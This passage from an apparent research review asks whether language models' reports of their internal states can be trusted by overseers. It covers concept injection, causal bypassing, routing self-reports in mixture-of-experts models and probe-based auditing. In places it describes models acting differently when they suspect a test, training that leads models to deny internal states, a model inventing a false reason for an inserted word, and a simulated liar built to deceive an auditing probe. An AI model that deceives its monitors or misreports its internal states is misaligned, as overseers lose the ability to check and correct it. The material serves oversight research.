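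Training Qwen3-8B on the results of such edits greatly improved its answers about whether an edit would change its own response. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on data about Llama, likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had learned how the model in their training data behaves, and showed no sign of consulting their own internal states.

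They regard their result as evidence against relying on NLAs for harder questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of a test changed a model's behaviour. That seems right to me. An NLA may well reveal that a model represents a test, but these experiments give us no reason to trust its description of how that representation affected the model's behaviour.

### Steps that nobody wrote down

A model that answers a maths problem immediately must do any intermediate work inside the network. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for immediate answers to 4,913 competition problems and applied an NLA just before each answer. A judge given the problem and the answer decided whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as a particular formula. This method tests plausibility more than truth, because a verbalizer that had only identified the type of problem could name the usual technique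 for it.

Bazzani and Mossing compare their test with one by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who looked more closely at the steps. Hu and Greenblatt gave about 900 easy competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and applied the public NLAs at the last token before the answer. The NLA for Qwen revealed almost nothing. The other two NLAs did better on the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of those problems.

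| What the description contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before a right answer: at least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 60% |
| Before a right answer: something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 16% |
| Before a wrong answer: at least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 14% | 21% |
| Before a wrong answer: something like a chain of reasoning | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The descriptions hardly ever included the steps behind a wrong answer, which are the ones an overseer would most want to see. We would expect this gap between right and wrong answers if the verbalizer recovered the problem and guessed the steps, since steps towards a right answer are easier to invent. But perhaps the models guessed at the problems they got wrong, in which case there were no steps to describe.

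Hu and Greenblatt couldn't rule out such guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem text alone, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten as from the real description. Hu and Greenblatt also varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup one dollar buys. For all three models, the average activation over these variants was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the reconstruction is little help in deciding which numbers the model was working with.

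An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote more fluent solutions, which made it less trustworthy. Given the activations for the problem text, it often produced a clean derivation of the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so it was presumably solving the problem itself rather than describing Qwen's reasoning.

The most convincing description of a mistake came when Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. Hu and Greenblatt edited the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours, then steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. Gemma then answered 6.

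Vectors from edits to other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time, which weakens the evidence that the description had identified the error. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for such a correction, the vector made for the problem worked in 11 cases, and one made for a different problem worked in 10. Adding a vector at that point could therefore correct a wrong answer even when the edited description was about another problem. The experiment with the reward for even numbers compared its edit only with a random vector. A vector from an unrelated edit would have been a stricter control, because it differs from the real one only in its subject.

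## Concepts planted in a model and the model's report of them

Nobody can observe whether a model suspects a test, but an experimenter can plant a chosen state in a model and ask the model about it. Lindsey calls this concept injection. It uses the same method as steering, but the purpose is to find out whether the model reports the added vector. The experimenter knows what they added and at which tokens, so they don't need a probe to read the state.

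To get a vector for "constellations", Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about constellations" and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

v = a(constellations) − ā

In a second prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added v at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply, and compared the results with runs in which he added nothing. In one trial with this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought about constellations, and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper.

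### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a description of an internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state.
- Internality: this influence does not pass through the model's own written output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

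The first two correspond roughly to the agreement and change conditions for tracking. Internality excludes a model that writes several sentences about the sea under strong steering and then concludes from them that it is thinking about the sea, because any reader could draw the same conclusion from those sentences.

The fourth criterion, that the model represents its own state, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and steers it towards the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because the steering makes that word likely. This answer would be accurate and grounded even if the model had represented nothing about its own state. Lindsey therefore first asks the model whether there is an injected thought, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for "love" should make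 "yes" more likely. He accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### One trial in five

Lindsey injected vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, reported the injection before using the word, and wrote coherently. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which was a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2. Opus 4 also did well, and the other seven Claude models did worse. None of these released models reported an injection in 100 runs without one. (All nine are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't describe current models.)

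With so few false alarms, a report of an injection is much more informative than a denial. If half of the trials contain an injection, a report makes an injection almost certain, while the absence of a report lowers the probability only from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

Some failures show that a state can shape a model's text without the model reporting it. In one trial with a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, the model denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported that someone had injected it. The model may have based that report on reading the word it had just written, so the report fails the internality criterion.

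Training after pretraining also affects the score. Models with only pretraining often claimed injections that weren't there, and none scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted false alarms from successes. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had many false alarms. The score therefore depends on a model's general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as on its access to the state.

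The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain its results. Random vectors led to reports of an injection in 9 of 100 trials, but only at four times the strength. The explanation in the prompt helped a good deal, since only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept when Lindsey just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual.

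Even successful replies contain claims that the experiment can't check. For example, Opus 4.1 added that the thought about constellations felt "artificially placed", a description the prompt may have suggested.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that a report can change along with a state without depending on it. The experimenter hopes for a single causal chain:

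intervention → state → report

But the intervention may have two separate effects:

intervention → state

intervention → report

In the second case, the report is correct whenever the experimenter changes the state, but the state does not help produce the report. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For example, fine-tuning could make a model risk-seeking and separately teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking. The description would be true at first, but it might not change if the model behaved differently in new circumstances.

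The change condition assumes that an experimenter can set the state without affecting anything else. Real interventions are less precise, so such a test also needs an argument that the intervention could not have produced the report except by changing that state.

In concept injection experiments, the model's naming of the concept is the weakest part of the evidence, because a vector for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely whether or not the model represents a thought about the ocean. Morris and Plunkett originally considered the yes/no answer about whether a concept was injected safe from this problem, since an ocean vector has nothing to do with the idea of injection. They added a note of doubt after a reader compared the model to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play. When a neuroscientist in the play stimulates a character's brain and asks whether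 he feels anything, the playwright will make the character answer yes so that the character can then claim to see an aardvark. Similarly, steering towards the ocean might lead a model to answer yes because that answer leads naturally to the word "ocean".

Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the ocean after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. This counts against the aardvark explanation, as do the detections of random vectors, which presumably don't correspond to any particular word. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because answering "yes" may still make the word easier to mention. Another participant in the discussion suggested a harder test, in which the prompt mentions injections of a different concept. A model that answered "yes" only so that it could mention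 the ocean should then tend to answer "no".

### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector is still present while the model answers, so it can affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) fixed the text of a first exchange and added a concept vector in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed that text. They removed the vector before asking whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The vector's effects then remained only in the stored keys and values, which are vectors that a language model computes for each token it reads and uses through attention when it processes later tokens.

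With the basic prompt, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so a test that only sampled answers would have found almost nothing. When the prompt also contained an argument that models can introspect, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect. Injecting the concept vector barely changed the answers to factual questions with clear answers, but it shifted the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer about injection, so part of the effect may be that injection disturbs any answer the model is unsure of. The noise control also doesn't rule out the aardvark explanation, because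 noise gives the model no topic to introduce.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also examined the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts an activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. They don't know why, but they cite related work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B. Removing directions associated with refusal raised that model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training may therefore teach models to deny internal states that they have some information about.

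In a further test, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a numbered list, which they reshuffled between runs. They measured how much the choice revealed about the concept with the mutual information, in bits:

I = Σ P(c, ĉ) · log₂ [P(c, ĉ) / (P(c) · P(ĉ))]

Here c is the injected concept and ĉ the chosen one. The result is 0 bits for guessing and log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, for perfect choices. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits in the late layers. The choice was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A push towards the word "death" can't explain why the model chose the right digit from a shuffled list. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may show only that the injected representation persisted, not that the model recognised it as injected.

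The explanatory document doesn't have the same effect on every model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the average accuracy on runs with and without an injection from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

### Whether something changed, and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the aardvark problem by asking for a position instead of a concept. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with that token's label or "none". They read only the first token of the answer, so answering "6" gives a model with an ocean vector at token 6 no chance to mention the ocean.

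Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the position of the injected concept in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The models answered "none" in 63% to 89% of runs without an injection. With random vectors of the same length, they located the injection less often than chance. These rates apply only to concepts that the models locate well, because the researchers had kept the 300 located best in an earlier round.

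The model's answer depends on two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change. Replacing the outputs of 32 gate heads with outputs from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To separate the two roles, gate-head outputs from an injection at one position were combined with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router-head run in 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate-head run in 3% to 5%.

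This is better evidence of grounding than the reports alone, because it identifies part of the route from the planted state to the answer. It also suggests that some states go unreported because the gate heads do not respond to them, which can happen even when the change in the heads' input is large. Concepts that the models located well changed that input only slightly more than poorly located ones did, but the heads' attention was much better aligned with those changes.

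### Detecting that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a grounded report of an injection may involve little self-knowledge. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the activations, but the program would not represent its own states as such. For introspection in a strong sense, they therefore require that the report depend on more than the input and that it come from representations about the model's other representations. The second requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

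Lindsey used only normal and injected runs, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same runs. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of run, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but didn't change its activations. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these runs as injections. This result alone proves little, because neither option was right. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to report no intervention.

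Singh and colleagues accept that a model might represent its state correctly without representing its cause, just as someone can know they are anxious without knowing whether coffee or the news is responsible. So the result counts against the claim that these models specifically detect interventions on their activations, but leaves open whether they have some access to the states themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* goes further and treats detecting an internal change as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. But a warning that something is unusual is of limited use to an overseer, since it doesn't reveal what the model believes or plans.

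Singh and colleagues also found that a study needs an input-only baseline even when it measures a state exactly. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations, a task that seemed to require access to those activations. For one version of the labels, a simple classifier that used only the vectors representing the input words before the first layer matched or beat the model.

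### Planted concepts that a model reports as seen

A model can also name a planted concept correctly but be wrong about its source. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models that accept images as well as text. On each trial, the model had to name the main object in an image, state whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought.

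Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did better than ordinary steering. In 34.7% of 150 trials with a plain grey image, it reported the injection, named the concept and did not claim to see it in the image. It falsely reported an injection in 3 of 972 runs without one. It gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when the researchers asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3% when they kept the injection and asked only for the first word that came to mind. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but correctly named the concept in only about 3% of trials.

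Gemma's success depended on small changes to the experiment. The standard prompt stated that an injected thought is separate from the image. The table shows how often the model named the concept only as a thought and how often it reported seeing it.

| Condition (grey image) | Only as a thought | As something seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Without the sentence about separateness | 10.0% | 65% |
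| Lindsey's introduction, adapted for images | 0% | 52% |
| Visual concept vector added at the image tokens | 0% | 47% |

Putting an unrelated object in the image reduced the first figure from 34.7% to 2.7%. Asking about the injection before the image reduced it to zero, but the concept had not disappeared. When the researchers added a second vector that made the model more likely to report an injection, the model again named the right concept as a thought in 38.7% of trials. Under Lindsey's adapted introduction, the same vector produced more claims of an injection but hardly any correct ones, and the model still reported the concept as something it had seen.

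The confusion also affected ordinary captions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 108 photographs and added a visual vector for an object that was not in them. The object appeared in 87% of the captions, although nobody had mentioned thoughts or injections. It appeared in none of the captions without the vector.

At the image tokens, the model reported random vectors as injections in up to 46% of trials but almost never reported the visual concept vectors. The random vectors were stronger in the most successful setting, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the model may fail to detect a planted state when it resembles something that belongs there.

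### Planted states and natural ones

A model could detect many injected concepts and still be unable to report its ordinary beliefs, so results from planted states may not generalise to natural ones. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections by comparing their activations with what the context would lead them to expect. This mechanism would miss most natural states, because they fit the context. For example, if a model suspects a test because the prompt looks like one, the suspicion is not an anomaly.

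Lindsey also acknowledges that models never encounter injection in training, and that a vector may represent something to the model besides the intended concept. An experimenter who knows exactly which vector they added may therefore not know everything it represents.

One of his experiments comes closer to ordinary use. He asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting bread only after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model evidently drew on states from before the reply to decide whether it had meant the word.

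This ability could be useful in practice, because users can insert words into a model's replies to manipulate it. The experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, while reporting injected thoughts worked best at a different layer, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The model's judgement about "bread" depended on an earlier state, but after accepting the word it invented a false reason for thinking of it, much as people explained their choice of a face they had rejected.

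### Comparing the causes of a report and a choice

Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences that a model acquires in training, which are at least less artificial than a vector added from outside. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute has a hidden weight pᵢ, and the character prefers the machine with the higher value of

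U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, the model saw only examples of the right choices, not the weights. The researchers asked it to report the weights in separate conversations. They also worked out the weights implied by its choices, as an independent measurement of its preferences. They measured faithfulness by the correlation between the implied and reported weights.

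Qwen3-32B learned to make good choices before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The later version also relied on layers five or six positions earlier for its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that existing mechanisms for putting information into words can access the preferences in these earlier layers. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B gave more accurate reports when they trained only its early layers.

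The model's reports could be accurate without depending on the preferences it uses to choose if it had learned the weights twice, once for choosing and once for reporting. To test for this, the researchers trained small additions to both versions of Qwen3-32B, with each addition covering one new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. The researchers then applied attribution patching to each addition, once for choices and once for reports.

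If a and b list the estimated contributions of its parts to choices and to reports, the similarity is their cosine:

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The models with accurate reports scored higher on average (0.34 against 0.08). In these models, both choices and reports depended most on layer 38. In the others, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49.

Attribution patching only estimates causal effects, so the researchers also tested them directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the addition's effect on the other task returned. Recovering the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the models with accurate reports.

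The test doesn't require understanding what a report means, so in principle it could work for reports too complicated for a person to check. But it compares groups and can't reliably classify a single model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence for a report and a low one as only weak evidence against it. All the models with accurate reports were built on the 3,000-step version and all the others on the 1,000-step version, so the test may have picked up some other difference between these two stages of training.

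A shared cause also justifies trusting only some kinds of report. A single stored preference could lead the model both to choose a particular washing machine and to state that Gregor cares about noise, even if the model has no access to how it made the choice. That is enough to trust its statement about Gregor's preference, but not its explanation of why it chose one machine over another. Atkinson and colleagues could interpret the similarity scores only because they could compare the reports with the model's choices. For a state with no such measurement, nobody yet knows what score should count as high.

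## Internal states that can be recorded exactly

The program that runs a language model can log every number it computes, and a few of these numbers have a plain meaning, such as the probability the model gave to the next word. By contrast, Atkinson and colleagues had to infer a model's preferences from its choices, and an experimenter who injects a concept can't be sure what else the vector represents. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that can be logged exactly. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their arm is without looking. Other people can see the arm and check the report, but they can't check most of what people report by introspection.

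### Which expert ranked first

Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the usual procedure. For an activation h, a router computes one score per expert with a learned matrix W:

g = W h

The router picks the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights αᵢ that add up to 1. If fᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

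Σ αᵢ · fᵢ(h)

With two chosen experts that score 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

Each of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 40 layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token. A random guess at which expert layer 17 ranked first for the word "cat" would be right once in 256 times. The program running the model can log the answer as the model processes the word, but the answer isn't in the conversation, and the model's output may not determine it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that if two experts compute the same result for an input and have equal weights, swapping them leaves every token probability unchanged.

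Someone who has the weights can find the routing by running the model, so it is hidden only from a reader who has the text but not the network. In *OD-MoE* (2025), a lower-precision copy predicted the full model's expert choices with 99.94% accuracy.

Geiping sets three conditions on a report:

- The state exists independently of the report, which doesn't change it, and an observer with full access to the computation can verify it.
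- The state is internal, so nobody can read it directly off the model's text, though enough computation might infer it.
- Natural changes in the state change the report, even when the visible text stays the same.

The first condition rules out the problem that Martorell and Bianchi found, where asking about a mood shifted the mood. A model computes its routing for "cat" when it reads the word, and a later question can't change that routing. The second condition is weaker than the agreement condition because it allows reports that a careful reader of the text could have predicted. The third is our change condition, with natural changes instead of interventions.

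### Training on the current state

Ordinary training never tests a model on its routing, so Geiping trained several models, mainly LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts per layer, to answer twelve types of question. Four types concern routing, four concern the model's prediction of the next token, and four concern the prediction read from an earlier layer with the logit lens. One of the logit-lens questions asks for the decision depth, the earliest layer from which the model's final top prediction stays in first place.

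In the first stage, the model completed template answers to questions about a token in a prompt. The correct answers came from the same pass through the network in which the model answered. Answers prepared in advance would have gone out of date, because each training step changes the weights and can change the routing. A model trained on outdated answers could improve only by guessing from the text. In the second stage, the model answered in its own words during conversations it had helped to write, and training corrected only the answer.

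Geiping also guarded against guesses based on the token alone. The model in *OpenMoE* (2024) sent a given token to the same expert whatever the context, so anyone could have reported its routing from a memorised list. By contrast, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" differed between sentences about rivers and sentences about finance. Geiping kept a lookup table of the most common answer for each token, question and layer. Examples that the table answered correctly counted for only a tenth as much in training.

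The table below gives the accuracy after both stages, in per cent, for models trained on one group of four questions.

| What the model had to report | Chance | Lookup table | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked expert | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| Top expert's share of the weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Nearest word with the same top expert | <0.01 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
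| Next token at a given rank | <0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 |
| Best prediction other than the actual next token | <0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Probability of the actual next token | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| Earlier layer: token at a given rank | <0.01 | 2.3 | 13.9 |
| Earlier layer: probability of the actual next token | 1.0 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Earlier layer: entropy | 5.6 | 18.8 | 24.5 |
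| Decision depth | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

The highest score in the table, 78.1%, is among the least impressive, because always giving the same answer would score 76.1%. Decision depth also barely beats the lookup table. The results for the top-ranked expert and entropy are much stronger, and a model trained only to name the top expert reached 70.5%. Percentages had to match exactly, so a score of 8.4% doesn't measure how close the wrong answers were.

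On questions that the lookup table got wrong, the model still named the top expert 44.7% of the time and gave the right entropy 52.3% of the time. (The routing figures can't both come from the same sample. If the table is right on 19% of the questions, 44.7% on the rest allows at most 55% overall.)

Entropy here measures how spread out a prediction is over the possible next tokens, and other evidence suggests that models represent it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped a model's activations by the entropy of its next prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve. Steering the model towards points on this curve hardly changed the entropy, so the activations seem to reflect entropy without controlling it. Geiping's training may have taught the model to describe something it already represented.

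### A better guesser than a lookup table

A lookup table uses one token at a time, and a predictor that sees the whole text can do better. *MoE-Beyond* (Gavhane, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) trained a small separate network to predict the routing of DeepSeek-V2-Lite from the tokens' embeddings and the layer number. On new prompts it reached an F1 score of 86.6%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 97.5%, which is less informative because only 6 of the 64 experts are active at once, so predicting that none is active would be right 90.6% of the time.

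These figures cover all the active experts, so they aren't comparable with the 62.8% for the top expert. But they show that an outsider can infer much of the routing. The obvious control is to train a second model on the same questions about the first, as Binder and colleagues did in 2024 for predictions of behaviour. Geiping's baselines don't include this control, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether a model consults its routing or has learned to predict it.

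Geiping also reports that training changed many of the right answers about the model's routing. In those cases the model mostly gave the new answer, so it had not just memorised its original routing. But a predictor trained on the current answers would also have followed the change.

Better evidence would come from cases where the routing changes but the text doesn't. These occur naturally because rounding errors depend on whether the computer processes a text alone or in a batch, and these errors can decide which of two almost tied experts ranks first. In these cases, the model still named one of the two, but it did no better than chance at naming the one that ranked first. It therefore failed the third condition in the only experiment that tested that condition directly. The test is very demanding, though, because if both experts take part either way, with almost equal weights, their order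 hardly affects the layer's output.

Geiping also forced the router to use different experts. The model's reports stayed more accurate than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. Chance is a low bar here. If a forced expert was one that the router had already ranked highly, a guesser who knew the likely candidates would also beat 1 in 32. A random replacement is the case where the text gives no help, and there the reports failed. (Forcing an expert can also damage the computation that a report depends on, so this failure doesn't prove that the model normally guesses.)

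The reports are thus often accurate, but these tests don't establish that they depend on the routing and not on the text.

### States outside the training

The skill did transfer to new versions of the same questions. The models could answer after more turns of conversation, and could report the routing of a token in their own earlier answer about routing. Qwen, GLM and OLMoE models could also report their routing to some extent.

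According to Geiping, Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that practice on states that can be checked might make a model's reports of other states more reliable. Geiping tested this with injected concepts, which the training had not covered. The table shows how often each model reported an injection, as a percentage.

| Trained to report | Injection present | No injection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
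| Routing | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Next-token predictions | 20.6 | 34.9 |
| Earlier-layer predictions | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| All twelve types | 11.5 | 8.0 |

The model trained on next-token predictions reported injections more often when there were none. It had become more likely to answer yes, but no better at distinguishing when there was an injection from when there wasn't. The models also didn't improve at predicting their own behaviour. They scored 38.4% to 39.9% after both stages, compared with 41.3% before.

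Training on all twelve types hardly changed the model's score on one set of maths problems (83.9% to 82.9%), but lowered it from 87.8% to 79.8% on a harder set. Geiping therefore slightly overstates the result when he concludes that the training leaves a model's abilities intact. He expects better training settings to remove such losses.

### Training chosen facts to stay readable

Geiping also checked whether the training had made the models' activations easier for probes to read, and found little difference. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which also contains the audit of a public NLA, makes this readability the goal of training. Its method, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read, so that an auditor can check a description against the probe's output.

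During training, small linear predictors called heads try to read the chosen facts from the activations at one layer. The model and the heads together minimise

L = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_heads is the heads' error, and w sets how much that error counts. The model can lower the second term only by keeping the facts readable. The heads and the model could adapt to each other, as a verbalizer and reconstructor do, so the paper measures readability with new probes fitted after training.

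Two simpler approaches didn't work. Training the model to make its activations more like their reconstructions erased facts that a probe had been able to read. When a probe was instead fitted once and the model then trained further, the probe's accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the facts, since an affine map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probe's accuracy.

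On the invented stories, fresh probes decoded the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. The model's loss rose by 0.001 nats per token, so it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. Descriptions from new NLAs for these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly, and no private codes appeared. The description of Mia's story now correctly placed her in a forest with a compass, and changing either "forest" or "compass" clearly lowered the reconstruction score. The description still included an invented ending, although the network had not yet processed that part of the story.

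The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Fresh probes detected these facts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP increased the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

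Although a probe could read the facts, only 44% to 46% of the words that the new verbalizers stated were true, up from 6% or less without RECAP. A redesigned reader reached only about 60%. An auditor would therefore do better to rely on the probe, which separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

The paper also simulated a liar that replaced a true word with whichever false word harmed the reconstruction least. This choice avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random lie caused. The probe still detected these lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model performed at chance.

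RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64. When training continued without the heads, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, though using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. Patching the activations that contained the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a probe can confirm that an activation contains a fact but not that the model is using it.

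### A pattern in the choice of words

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, avoids this last problem by building networks that can't reach an answer without using the recorded states. The input is four numbers from 0 to 15, and the network learns to compute

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod" gives the remainder after division. The part that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that computes the answer y receives only z₃.

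The network can reach the same answer through different internal states. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, it gets z₂ = 4, z₃ = 5 and the answer 5. If the experimenter changes z₂ to 12, z₃ becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. A reader who sees only the prompt and the answer cannot tell which states the network went through.

Belay's software records z₂ and attaches a cryptographic code that exposes any later change to the record. The recorded value then influences the wording of short reports, but not their content. At each of 24 places in a report, a text generator chooses among eight acceptable words, and z₂ makes four of them slightly more likely. No single word reveals the value, so a detector compares the choices across eight reports with the patterns for all 16 possible values.

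The detector identified the right value for both paths in all 128 matched pairs, and in another 128 pairs that Belay had sealed before training. A small transformer gave the same results. The wording therefore changes with the state, even when the prompt and the answer stay the same.

However, it does so because software outside the network reads the state and passes it to the text generator. The network doesn't describe anything, and anyone who controlled the software could produce a false pattern. Belay accepts that a separate authenticated record, where possible, would be simpler and stronger evidence. He has not tested the pattern on free-form or edited text.

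### The states people want described

Belay's state was easy to record because he had designed the network around it. He also trained three transformers on the same task using only the final answers, and all three learned it perfectly. In the one he examined, probes at 20 locations failed to recover z₂ reliably. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time, above the 6.25% expected by chance but below the 70% he had required. The model may have encoded z₂ in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also never have represented the full state, because 4 and 12 lead to the same answer and the task didn't require distinguishing them.

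Every mixture-of-experts model has expert choices, but they reveal little that an overseer would ask about. An overseer can't tell what the model believes or plans from the fact that expert 17 ranked first. Labeling the expert "legal language" would require the same tests as labeling a neuron. Much of the information in the routing is also in the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the expert choices alone.

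People want to know whether a model is confident in its answer, and entropy comes closer to measuring that. But entropy can be high just because the model might write either "big" or "large", which doesn't change the fact being stated. Geiping's training on next-token predictions, including their entropy, didn't clearly improve the model's confidence ratings on trivia questions. The calibration error fell slightly, from 0.199 to 0.181, but the ratings became somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75).

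RECAP could in principle be used for more interesting states, but its heads need correct answers to learn from. A developer can easily look up whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens. To train the heads to detect whether a model believes it is being tested, the developer could only label the prompts as tests or real use, and the heads might then learn to recognise prompts that look like tests, whatever the model believed.

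## Whether an independent measurement is necessary for trust

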